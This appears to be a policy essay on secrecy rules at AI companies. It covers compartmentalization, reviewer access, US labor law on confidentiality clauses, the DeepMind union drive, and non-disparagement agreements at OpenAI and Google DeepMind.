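General Groves compartmentalized information throughout the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. He wanted each person to know everything needed for their job and nothing else. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow much freer discussion, because the physicists could not solve their problems without talking to each other.

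Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in 1944. He worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

The freer rules at Los Alamos probably let Fuchs learn more from other groups than stricter compartments would have. But he worked on implosion himself, so any need-to-know rule would have given him the information that mattered most. Compartments did limit other spies. David Greenglass, a machinist at the same laboratory, also passed information to the Soviet Union but had far less to give than Fuchs.

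Rules on speech didn't stop Fuchs either. British law bound him to secrecy, but a court convicted him under the Official Secrets Act in 1950, after he had passed on secrets. A secrecy rule mostly affects people who are willing to obey it, but it is still useful because honest people can be careless. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were especially worried about employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk. An NDA backed by good training can reduce that risk.

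If a speech rule is mainly meant to prevent careless talk, the company loses little security by exempting a careful report to a regulator. The exemption lets an honest engineer report a safety concern without breaking the rule, and it doesn't help a spy, who would ignore the rule anyway.

### What compartments cost

OpenAI moved toward compartmentalizing its work in 2025. Staff could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice known as "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. People working on the model o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The Financial Times relied on several unnamed people close to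 OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

OpenAI had good reason to do some of this, since tents would have left less in the staff forum for the hacker to find in 2023. But the changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tents don't prevent this technique, which is called distillation.

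The most serious drawback of limiting access is that safety staff may not see what they have to judge. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled an example from the Manhattan Project. Because of secrecy, people at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing how little uranium could start a chain reaction in water. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman, who told the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for Oak Ridge's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The staff got the information and changed the plant.

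An AI company can reproduce this problem by accident. Suppose a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and only the training team is allowed to know about it. The monitoring team then sees worse results without knowing why. It could ask for a summary, as Chen did, but the summary would come from the team whose method caused those results. Chen's colleagues had no reason to mislead her, but a team close to a launch deadline may have one.

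Compartments also keep colleagues from comparing concerns. If one engineer knows about a skipped test and another, in a different compartment, knows about an earlier launch date, both may miss a pattern. In RAND's strictest version of the Chen example, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment, so she couldn't ask whether anyone there shared her worry.

Monitoring can make this worse. From level 3 up, the company logs transfers between compartments, and anyone who requests material from several of them triggers an alert. This is a sensible way to catch spies, but it also flags safety researchers who are gathering evidence of a problem.

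Limiting access also slows work. The 20 experts in the RAND study disagreed over whether the strictest measures were worth the harm to productivity and company culture, although neither side denied that the harm was great. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated systems soon.

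### Standing access for reviewers

The best remedy is to give a few safety reviewers and board members standing access, so they don't have to ask the team they are examining for permission. The company logs what they open, as it does for everyone else.

Anthropic partly follows this approach. In its policy, it commits to sharing final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and minimally redacted copies with all staff who have regular clearance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, get each report along with the internal feedback on it. Employees who read the full version can object if the public version leaves out something important.

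That is a real check on the company's public statements but a weaker one on the report itself, because the company's own experts draft it and its chief executive approves it. In the case of the memo about the skipped safety test, the team had recorded the test as done, so an honest drafter working from that record would repeat the error. A reviewer with access to the logs of the computers that run the tests would find that nobody had run it, and no engineer would have to risk her job to report it.

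Reviewers should have standing access to test records, incident logs and descriptions of training methods. They also need the full list of compartments, since they can't ask to see a project they have never heard of. They seldom need a copy of the weights or working examples of a bypass, and when they do, a second person can approve the request.

A reviewer who can see into every compartment is the person a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit, and one with Fuchs's loyalties could do more harm than Fuchs did. The company can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by keeping the group of reviewers small, vetting its members and having them read the most sensitive files on systems that don't allow copying. I think the remaining risk is worth accepting for perhaps five or ten people, in a company where hundreds may already know some of the same secrets.

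Access to the log should be restricted as well. If the manager who ordered the false record can see that a reviewer opened the test files, he will know about the review and may know whom to retaliate against. Alerts about reviewers should go to someone outside the management line they are examining, such as a security officer who answers to the board. Reviewers also need the true versions of documents. RAND's level 4 includes planting slightly altered versions of secret documents to trace leaks, and a reviewer who receives one may judge a training method the company doesn't use.

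Board members will rarely have the time or technical skill to read raw logs, so giving them access does little good unless a reviewer who reports directly to them reads the logs. If the board learns that a test was skipped and approves the launch anyway, whether the reviewer may tell a regulator depends on her contract and the law, not on access controls.

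## Writing rules that leave workers free to organize

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main federal limit on what a confidentiality rule may forbid ordinary staff to discuss. It protects concerted activity whether or not the workers have a union, and a rule can violate the act even if the company never enforces the rule. In the case of the engineer's memo, her company may restrict discussion of the filter bypass but generally not what her team says about its 70-hour weeks.

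### What the act protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively, and engage in other "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) makes it illegal for an employer to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use those rights. Anyone may file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), normally within six months. The Board's general counsel acts as prosecutor and decides whether to take the case to an administrative law judge, whose decision the Board's members can review. If the general counsel drops the charge, the worker can't bring the claim to court herself.

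An activity is concerted if employees carry it out together or on each other's authority. In the leading case, *Meyers Industries*, an employer fired Kenneth Prill, a truck driver, after he refused to drive a vehicle with bad brakes and called state inspectors. The Board held in 1984, and again in 1986, that section 7 did not protect him because he had acted alone. In the second decision, it added that a single worker's activity can be concerted if she is trying to start group action or is bringing a group's complaint to management.

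The Board has changed how broadly it reads that addition. In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), an airport baggage porter told his supervisor in front of colleagues that "we" had received no tip for a similar job, and the Board found that his complaint was not concerted activity. In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), the Board dropped the *Alstate* approach and returned to considering all the circumstances. Crystal Carey, the general counsel since January, announced in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she would urge the Board to reconsider *Miller Plastic*.

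A complaint does not become concerted just because it is sent to many coworkers. In May 2026 the Board upheld a judge's ruling that Apple had lawfully fired Ellen Shen, a software developer, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026). Shen had sent mass emails and Slack messages to coworkers about her personal issues with management, and the judge found that the act did not protect those messages. An employee who posts a grievance in a company-wide channel is safer if she asks colleagues to act with her or says whom she is speaking for.

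The activity must also be for mutual aid or protection, meaning it aims to improve the workers' situation as workers. The Supreme Court read this broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed writing a "right-to-work" law into the state constitution and criticized a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. Their employer controlled neither, but the Court found the newsletter protected. Workers may seek better conditions through legislatures, agencies and courts, and may support employees of other companies. The Court also said that at some point the link to employees' interests becomes too weak for the activity to be protected, but it did not define that point.

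### Who is covered at an AI lab

The act excludes supervisors, whom it defines by their authority rather than their job title. A supervisor can use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline, promote, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to recommend such steps effectively. A "technical lead" who reviews colleagues' code is probably not a supervisor, but one who decides their bonuses probably is. The act also excludes independent contractors, so a freelancer who labels training data through an online platform may have no protection, while a data-labeling firm's employee who does the same work is protected.

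Courts have also excluded managerial employees from labor-law protection, meaning people who make company policy or use their own discretion to put it into effect. In 1980 the Supreme Court put Yeshiva University's professors in this group because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. Most AI researchers have nothing like that authority, but a safety lead who can block a launch might, and so might the reviewer with standing access who reports to the board of directors. A company that gives its safety staff real power may therefore be removing their labor-law protection, and it should protect them by contract instead.

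A researcher does not lose section 7 rights under the National Labor Relations Act by having access to the company's most sensitive information. In labor law, a "confidential employee" is someone who assists the managers who set labor policy, such as an assistant to the head of human resources. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that everyone with access to confidential business information loses the act's protection in *NLRB v. Hendricks County* (1981).

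Even with managers, policy-makers and labor-relations staff excluded, the act probably covers 75 to 85 percent of a lab's own US employees, including most of the researchers and engineers who know its technical secrets. This is a rough estimate based on a lab with 1,000 US employees. If every manager has eight direct reports, the lab has about 125 managers. If another 25 to 50 people are policy-makers or labor-relations staff, the act covers about 825 to 850 employees. With five reports per manager, there would be 200 managers, and the act would cover 750 employees or slightly more.

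### Three tests for a confidentiality rule

A rule against employees discussing their salaries is plainly illegal. Most disputes are about neutral rules, which don't mention pay or unions but may be broad enough to cover them. The Board has used three tests for such rules since 2004.

| Decision | When a neutral rule is unlawful | "All internal information is confidential" |
|---|---|---|
| *Lutheran Heritage* (2004) | Employees would reasonably read it as forbidding protected activity | Probably unlawful |
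| *Boeing* (2017) | Its likely effect on workers' rights outweighs the employer's reasons for it | Uncertain |
| *Stericycle* (2023) | Employees could reasonably read it as discouraging protected activity, and the employer cannot show that a narrower rule would fail | Almost certainly unlawful |

*Lutheran Heritage* also made a neutral rule unlawful if the employer adopted it in response to union activity or used it to restrict protected activity. Under *Boeing*, the Board sorted rules into categories and treated some rules as always lawful. Crowell & Moring's *NLRB Establishes New Standard for Determining Lawfulness of Workplace Rules* explains that the result for rules in the middle category depended on the particular rule and employer. In 2018 the Board's general counsel put confidentiality rules covering "employer business" in general into that middle category, and rules limited to proprietary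 or customer information into the lawful one.

In *Stericycle*, decided in August 2023, the Board overruled *Boeing* and returned to a revised form of *Lutheran Heritage*, according to the NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*. It objected, among other things, that *Boeing* had made whole types of rules lawful "essentially without regard" to how an employer had drafted them. The Board now reads a rule as an employee would who depends on the job for income and is thinking about protected activity. The employer's intent is irrelevant, according to a passage reproduced in the National Law Review, and a restrictive reading need only be reasonable, even if a harmless reading is reasonable too. The rule is then presumed unlawful unless the employer proves that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that no narrower rule would serve.

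A pending case against Honeywell resembles one an AI company might face. Stephen Ferguson, a project manager in Ohio, had to sign a nine-page secrecy agreement before he started work in June 2022. Its definition of confidential information included "knowledge, data, information", "compilations of data" and "financial information, operating and cost data". On March 10, 2026, a judge found the agreement unlawful under *Stericycle* because an employee thinking of discussing wages with a colleague or a union would reasonably read those words as forbidding it.

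The prosecutor then changed sides. In June, Brinker argued in *Counsel for the General Counsel's Answering Brief to Respondent's Exceptions* that the Board should overrule *Stericycle* and find Honeywell's agreement lawful. Brinker gave two main reasons. An employee who reads the whole agreement, starting with its title about trade secrets and proprietary information, would understand that it concerns business secrets and not wages. Employers also can't draft rules with confidence if nearly every rule can be challenged under its broadest reading.

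The second point is somewhat persuasive, especially for small firms without a labor lawyer. The first seems weaker to me. A salary is financial information, and an employee who wonders whether she may mention hers will probably look at the definition, not the title. Honeywell could have removed the doubt by adding one sentence saying that employees may discuss their pay.

*Stericycle* is still the test for drafting workplace rules, although it may not last. President Trump removed a Board member and the previous general counsel early in 2025, and the Board lacked a quorum for most of that year. It regained one on January 7, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026). By custom the Board overrules its precedents only with three votes, and by late summer Republicans held a 3-1 majority. In September that majority overruled a precedent for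 the first time, rejecting a set of tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

In her August memo, Carey listed *Stericycle* among the decisions she wants overturned, but she also told the Board's regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing law. No reported decision had overruled *Stericycle* by early December 2026. *A New NLRB Majority*, by the law firm Taft, predicts that the Board will adopt a less strict standard but finds it unclear whether the Board will return to *Boeing*, since critics thought that test too complicated. Companies have little reason to wait for a new standard, because a rule narrow enough for *Stericycle* would also pass the two older tests, and a rule written for a future, looser test is illegal today.

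### Is speech about AI risk protected?

Suppose the engineer and her four teammates write an open letter. Section 7 protects the letter if it is about their hours, but protection is much less certain if they write only that the company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Five people signing one letter are acting in concert, so the remaining question is whether they are doing it for mutual aid or protection.

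Cases from health care and transport are the closest guide, because workers there also warn of dangers to the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nursing-home employees called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The Board held that the act did not protect the call, because they made it out of concern for the residents, not over their own working conditions. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school committee that was about to give their routes to another company. The Board protected the drivers whose letters were mainly about their own jobs and conditions, but not those who wrote only about general safety or attacked the new company.

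But the Board has also protected complaints where the two concerns overlap. In *Valley Hospital Medical Center* (2007), it sided with a nurse who had spoken publicly about how low staffing affected patients. The number of nurses on a shift affects both patient safety and each nurse's workload.

People who want section 7 to cover AI risk can build a good argument on that case. The size of a safety team, the time it gets before a launch and the computing power it may use are working conditions that also affect public risk. An engineer whose manager orders her to record a skipped test as done has a personal interest in refusing, because she may be blamed if the model later causes harm. Under *Eastex*, the team can take such concerns to a legislature. Often only the workers know that a workplace problem and a public risk have the same cause.

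The opposing argument is that a catastrophe would harm AI workers as members of the public, like everyone else. If that kind of harm were enough, a complaint about almost any dangerous product would count as labor activity, and the limit in *Eastex* would have no effect. American labor law also mostly lets management decide what to build and when to release it, even where there is a union.

I think the second argument would win if the letter discusses only catastrophic risk, particularly before the current Board. The first argument is better if the letter connects that risk to the signers' own staffing, deadlines or instructions. The connection has to be real and has to appear in the letter itself, because it may be too late for a lawyer to point it out after the firings.

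### Talking to the press or an outside group

Section 7 can protect workers who go to a newspaper, a union or a campaign group, a wider range of recipients than most whistleblower laws allow. The main limit comes from *Jefferson Standard*, a 1953 Supreme Court case. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets attacking its programs as second-rate, without mentioning the dispute or their working conditions. The station fired ten of them. The Court upheld the firings because the leaflets were a disloyal attack on the company's product that the technicians had not connected to any labor issue.

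The Board has since asked whether an appeal to outsiders shows its connection to a labor dispute, and whether it is so disloyal, reckless or maliciously false that it should lose protection. Courts can be stricter on disloyalty than the Board. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's shops who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The posters made the labor demand obvious, and the Board ruled that they were protected, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that their attack on the product was disloyal enough to lose protection. AI staff who tell a reporter that their company's model is unsafe, in order to win more safety staff, run the same risk.

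Labor law also doesn't give workers a general right to release documents. Employees may usually talk about working conditions they learned about in the course of their jobs, but someone who searches restricted files or hands over a real trade secret can lose legal protection. The engineer's team could tell a journalist that two months of 70-hour weeks had left them too tired to test carefully, but they could not attach the working examples of the bypass.

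### How technology cases have ended

The best-known case of a technology company firing workers over an open letter ended without a ruling on whether the letter was protected. In June 2022, SpaceX employees circulated a letter that called Elon Musk's public behavior a distraction and embarrassment and asked the company to apply its conduct policies evenly. SpaceX fired several of the people involved. The general counsel's office of the National Labor Relations Board issued a complaint in January 2024, and SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Board's case. The Board dropped the case early in 2026, after another federal agency concluded that SpaceX fell under the Railway Labor Act, which governs railroads and airlines.

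An AI developer that transports nothing could not use that last route, but it could make the constitutional argument, at least in the states that this appeals court covers (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi). A fired researcher should therefore expect years of delay even if her claim is good. Ferguson filed his charge against Honeywell in October 2023 and got a judge's decision 29 months later, and the general counsel then sided with the company.

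An individual filed a charge against Scale AI, an AI data-labeling company, on August 11, 2026, alleging retaliation for concerted activities, according to the NLRB's *Scale AI* (2026). The charge is open, and the Board has made no findings.

State law has produced a clearer result. In 2016 an anonymous Google employee sued the company in California over its confidentiality rules. He alleged that staff could not even write a novel about working at a Silicon Valley technology company without Google's approval. He relied on state laws that stop employers from forbidding workers to disclose their wages or working conditions, or to report violations of law. A trial judge dismissed most of the case, ruling that such questions were for the National Labor Relations Board to decide. A state appeals court revived it in 2020 in *Doe v. Google*, and in 2023 Google reportedly agreed to pay $27 million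 to settle.

A settlement does not establish that the rules were illegal. The appeals ruling is more useful because it lets workers enforce these California laws in court without waiting for the Board or its general counsel. The statute on working conditions also doesn't require concerted activity, so it can cover someone who speaks alone, as Shen did, if she discloses information about those conditions. It does not permit disclosing trade secrets. For labs based in San Francisco, a change of majority in Washington will therefore remove only part of the legal risk of a broad rule.

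### The union drive at Google DeepMind

British law protects union members and union activities but has no general equivalent of section 7 for unorganized workers who act together. It does let a union that shows enough support get official help to make an employer bargain, and it does not exclude supervisors as the American act does.

Google DeepMind's staff in Britain are trying to use that process. On November 12, 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). The unions complained that management had not engaged seriously in earlier talks about voluntary recognition. Google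 DeepMind responded that it had acted in good faith from the start.

WIRED put the number of staff covered at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gave 1,200 for the London office. The two reports may be counting different groups. The ballot had not been held by December 1, and organizers expected it within months. Steinhorn wrote that the union would win if more people voted for it than against it, although the organizers hope over half the office will vote.

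The drive began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. The organizers object to contracts with the US and Israeli militaries and want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. The employees Steinhorn interviewed say the company's legal position is that they may bargain only over holiday pay and hours.

The company is mostly right about what it can be forced to discuss. Under the statutory procedure, bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add other topics. A union could win the ballot and still have no legal means of making Google negotiate about military work. It would have to rely on persuasion and on the difficulty of replacing its members, which gives them considerable leverage in this office. American staff who want to influence what a lab builds face a similar obstacle, because the law in both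 countries gives workers much stronger rights over their terms of employment than over the purpose of their work.

Union recruiting has become easier in Britain as well. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. In the United States, employers can usually keep outside organizers off their property, so staff depend more on talking to each other. An overbroad confidentiality rule therefore does more damage there.

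### Rewriting one clause

"All internal information is confidential" is short and easy to remember, and under *Stericycle* it is almost certainly illegal. A company could replace it with this:

> Unless the company authorizes it, you may not give anyone outside the company, or colleagues who lack access, any of the following: model weights; unpublished training methods and source code; working methods for defeating a safeguard or causing serious harm with a model; unfixed security flaws; results of model tests, until the model launches; unannounced products and launch dates; unpublished revenue and fundraising figures; or customers' data. This rule does not restrict what you say about pay, benefits, hours, workload, staffing, discipline, safety at work or other working conditions, whether yours or your colleagues', and you may discuss them with colleagues, a union, a government agency, a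 journalist or anyone else. If a document covers both working conditions and the confidential items listed above, you must remove those items before sharing the part about working conditions. If your job gives you access to personnel or payroll records, you may not disclose other people's records that you see only through that job, but you may still discuss your own pay and conditions. You may report a concern to a government agency without asking or telling the company.

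The most important change is the list in paragraph 1, which replaces "all internal information" with things that a thief, a rival or an attacker could use, so the company can give a business reason for each item. "Unpublished revenue and fundraising figures" replaces Honeywell's "financial information" and doesn't cover salaries. The list also leaves out the identities and skills of employees, which Honeywell's definition included. Workers can't organize if they aren't allowed to say who works there, even though a company may want to hide this information from recruiters.

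The rule keeps test results secret only until launch. A judge would question this restriction most, because test results can show whether a safety team had enough time. The end date makes the restriction easier to defend as the narrowest one that works.

Paragraph 2 uses everyday words because many employees don't know what section 7 is. Lawyers often prefer a savings clause, a sentence saying that nothing in the agreement limits rights under the National Labor Relations Act. An employee who has to look up a statute to find out whether she may mention her workload may well say nothing. Honeywell's severance agreement had a savings clause, and the judge held that it did not cure the overbroad terms around it. Naming journalists and unions will make some managers uncomfortable, but leaving them out could lead staff to assume that talking to them is forbidden.

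Paragraph 3 applies the document-splitting method so that one secret line does not make a whole complaint secret. Paragraph 4 does restrict what people in payroll can say, but this is fair because they are entrusted with their colleagues' information. It covers only records they see solely through that work, so they can still talk about their own jobs. The last paragraph prevents the list in paragraph 1 from being read as a ban on telling a regulator about a failed test. It also means the employee doesn't have to reveal that she is making a report.

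Under this rule, the engineer's team could tell a reporter about the 70-hour weeks and the shortage of staff, but not about the bypass, the training trick or the launch date. It is less clear whether they could name the safety test they skipped. Before launch, the company could argue that this reveals a test result, and the team could answer that it shows how the workload affected their work. If the company punished them for naming the test, it would be relying on the weaker interpretation of its own rule.

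Firing someone for protected activity is illegal even if the rule cited in the dismissal letter is lawful. Adopting a rule in response to protected activity can also make the rule unlawful, however it is worded. If a company introduces a new clause a week after staff circulate a petition, for example, the Board may find that it did so because of the petition.

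## Drafting employment and exit agreements

Most workplace rules lose their force when an employee leaves, because the company can no longer discipline her, but a contract can bind her for life. Employees also have little power to bargain over these contracts, because they sign the employment agreement when they want the job and the exit agreement when the company still owes them something.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

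Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to Vox's investigation, as quoted by the programmer Willison. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

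The threat depended on several documents. The papers that set up the holding company for employees' equity gave OpenAI wide power over it. Under a separation letter, departing staff then had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to Vox's report as quoted by Hasnain. The exit agreement they had to sign contained the ban on criticism.

Companies normally pay for such promises with severance money, but OpenAI was offering people units they already had. Under American contract law, a promise to hand over what one already owes usually can't make a new agreement binding, so a court might have refused to enforce the ban. OpenAI could have answered that the holding company's documents allowed it to cancel the units, but no court decided the question.

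Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote that the equity he gave up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He had no particular criticism to make at the time, but he wanted to be free to make one later. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

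Vox published its investigation on May 17. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. In a memo to former staff, OpenAI wrote that it had never canceled any vested equity and never would. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit paperwork.

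Altman said he had not known about the equity terms. But Business Insider reported, based on documents Vox published, that he had signed the holding company's incorporation papers in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day deadline. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Their signatures don't prove that either man read every clause. If neither did, a harsh term remained in place for five years because nobody with authority had to review it again.

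More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, and AIWI found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without saying so, since most people have no reason to announce it. But someone who never saw the memo, or doubts that it covers her, may still be keeping quiet.

Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had been removing them since June 1 and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so. Anthropic also promised not to enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. It is unclear who would decide whether criticism of a military contract, for example, counts as a safety concern.

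### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

OpenAI put its non-disparagement clause in exit agreements, but Google DeepMind in Britain put one in the employment contract. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on October 20, 2026, because she objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel and its new agreement with the Pentagon, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. She then criticized the company publicly, although her contract banned her from doing so for life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired, but that being sued by Google was a different kind of risk.

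Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. The Washington Post examined one of the contracts, interviewed two employees and published its report on November 3, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The Post also reported that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). One employee told the newspaper that the public often learns about harms from AI only when staff speak out. An employee also said that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

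Google responded that it does not enforce the clause against people who have left. It has removed the post-employment part from new contracts, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that existing contracts remain unchanged. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that a spokesperson told the Post the company had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Google has not disclosed how many people have the lifelong version.

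The staff are right to want the old contracts amended. Under English law, staff who rely on a company's clear promise not to enforce a contract can often hold the company to that promise, but the company may be able to withdraw it by giving reasonable notice. The two sides could also dispute what an executive promised staff. The loser of an English lawsuit generally pays most of the winner's legal costs, so even a small chance of losing to Google could frighten an engineer. Google's assurance also covers only people who have left, so it doesn't protect current employees who warn the public about an ongoing project.

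Outside ratings had not reflected the problem. AIWI noted that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Google 7 out of 10 in January 2026 on whether its secrecy agreements leave room for safety whistleblowing. Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a company's private contracts can be more restrictive than its score suggests.

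### The SEC complaint and Rule 21F-17

On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking the agency to enforce its rules against OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter followed a formal complaint. The whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had made employees give up their federal right to whistleblower awards, as VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive' NDAs* (2024) reported.

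That right can be worth a lot of money. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects in large cases. According to Bullock and Arnold, it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2012. That averages about $5 million each, though a few huge awards raise the average.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. Under the rule, "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, and enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The SEC has used it against several kinds of contract:

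| Company | Year | Penalty | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | $130,000 | Warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing them outside without the legal department's approval |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | $225,000 | Had departing staff give up whistleblower awards |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | $10 million | Banned staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC |
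| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | $18 million | Had clients sign settlements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves |

The SEC knew of nobody whom KBR's wording had stopped from reporting, so wording alone can break the rule. Monolith's case is the closest match to OpenAI's, because the company was privately held and the dispute concerned exit papers. Its fine was only about an eighth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. To collect deferred pay, departing employees of D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, had to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, a condition that resembles OpenAI's use of equity.

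No outcome of the OpenAI complaint has become public. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that July, and in August Senator Chuck Grassley asked him how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) called the contracts illegal, though this is the judgment of a whistleblower law firm rather than a finding by the SEC.

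Even a complete victory would have had limited effect, because Rule 21F-17 protects an engineer who tells the SEC that her company misled investors about a safety test, but not one who tells a health agency that the model could help someone make a toxin.

### Other limits in American law

Under a second federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)), nobody is liable under trade-secret law for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers secrets in court filings made under seal, which the public can't read.

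Employers must include notice of this immunity, or a reference to a policy that explains it, in any contract that governs an employee's or contractor's use of confidential information. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it can't make the worker pay its legal fees or recover the extra damages that courts award for deliberate theft. The penalty is light, and many companies meet the requirement with a paragraph that few employees read.

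The immunity also has gaps. It covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it may not help an employee who discloses that the company skipped a test no law required. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It protects against trade-secret claims but doesn't expressly rule out claims for breach of contract. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer sue an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because the judge could not yet tell whether the employee met the conditions for immunity. An employee with a good defense may therefore have to spend months in litigation before it helps her.

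Labor law limits severance terms too. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 workers severance pay if they agreed not to disparage it or reveal the terms. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was illegal, because workers who signed would give up their right to act together. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning. The precedent still stood in September 2026, but companies shouldn't expect it to last under the Board's new majority. It also doesn't protect supervisors, some of whom are best placed to know why a company skipped a test.

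California gives staff more durable protection. Since 2022, state law has barred employers from making people sign away their right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, whether as a condition of employment or in a severance agreement. The ban covers harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement must state that the employee keeps this right, and the employer must give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. To disclose dangers that may be lawful, staff need other protection, such as the ban on gagging contracts in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

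### Gags in British contracts

Liguori's colleagues could use a simple rule from British law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. The rule covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and the parties can't opt out of it.

But this rule leaves most of a lifelong ban on criticism in place. A protected disclosure must convey information about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and the law sets stricter conditions for telling a newspaper than for telling a regulator. A former engineer who writes that the company's military contracts are immoral is mainly giving an opinion, so the rule may not cover her. She may also not know in advance which of her sentences it would protect.

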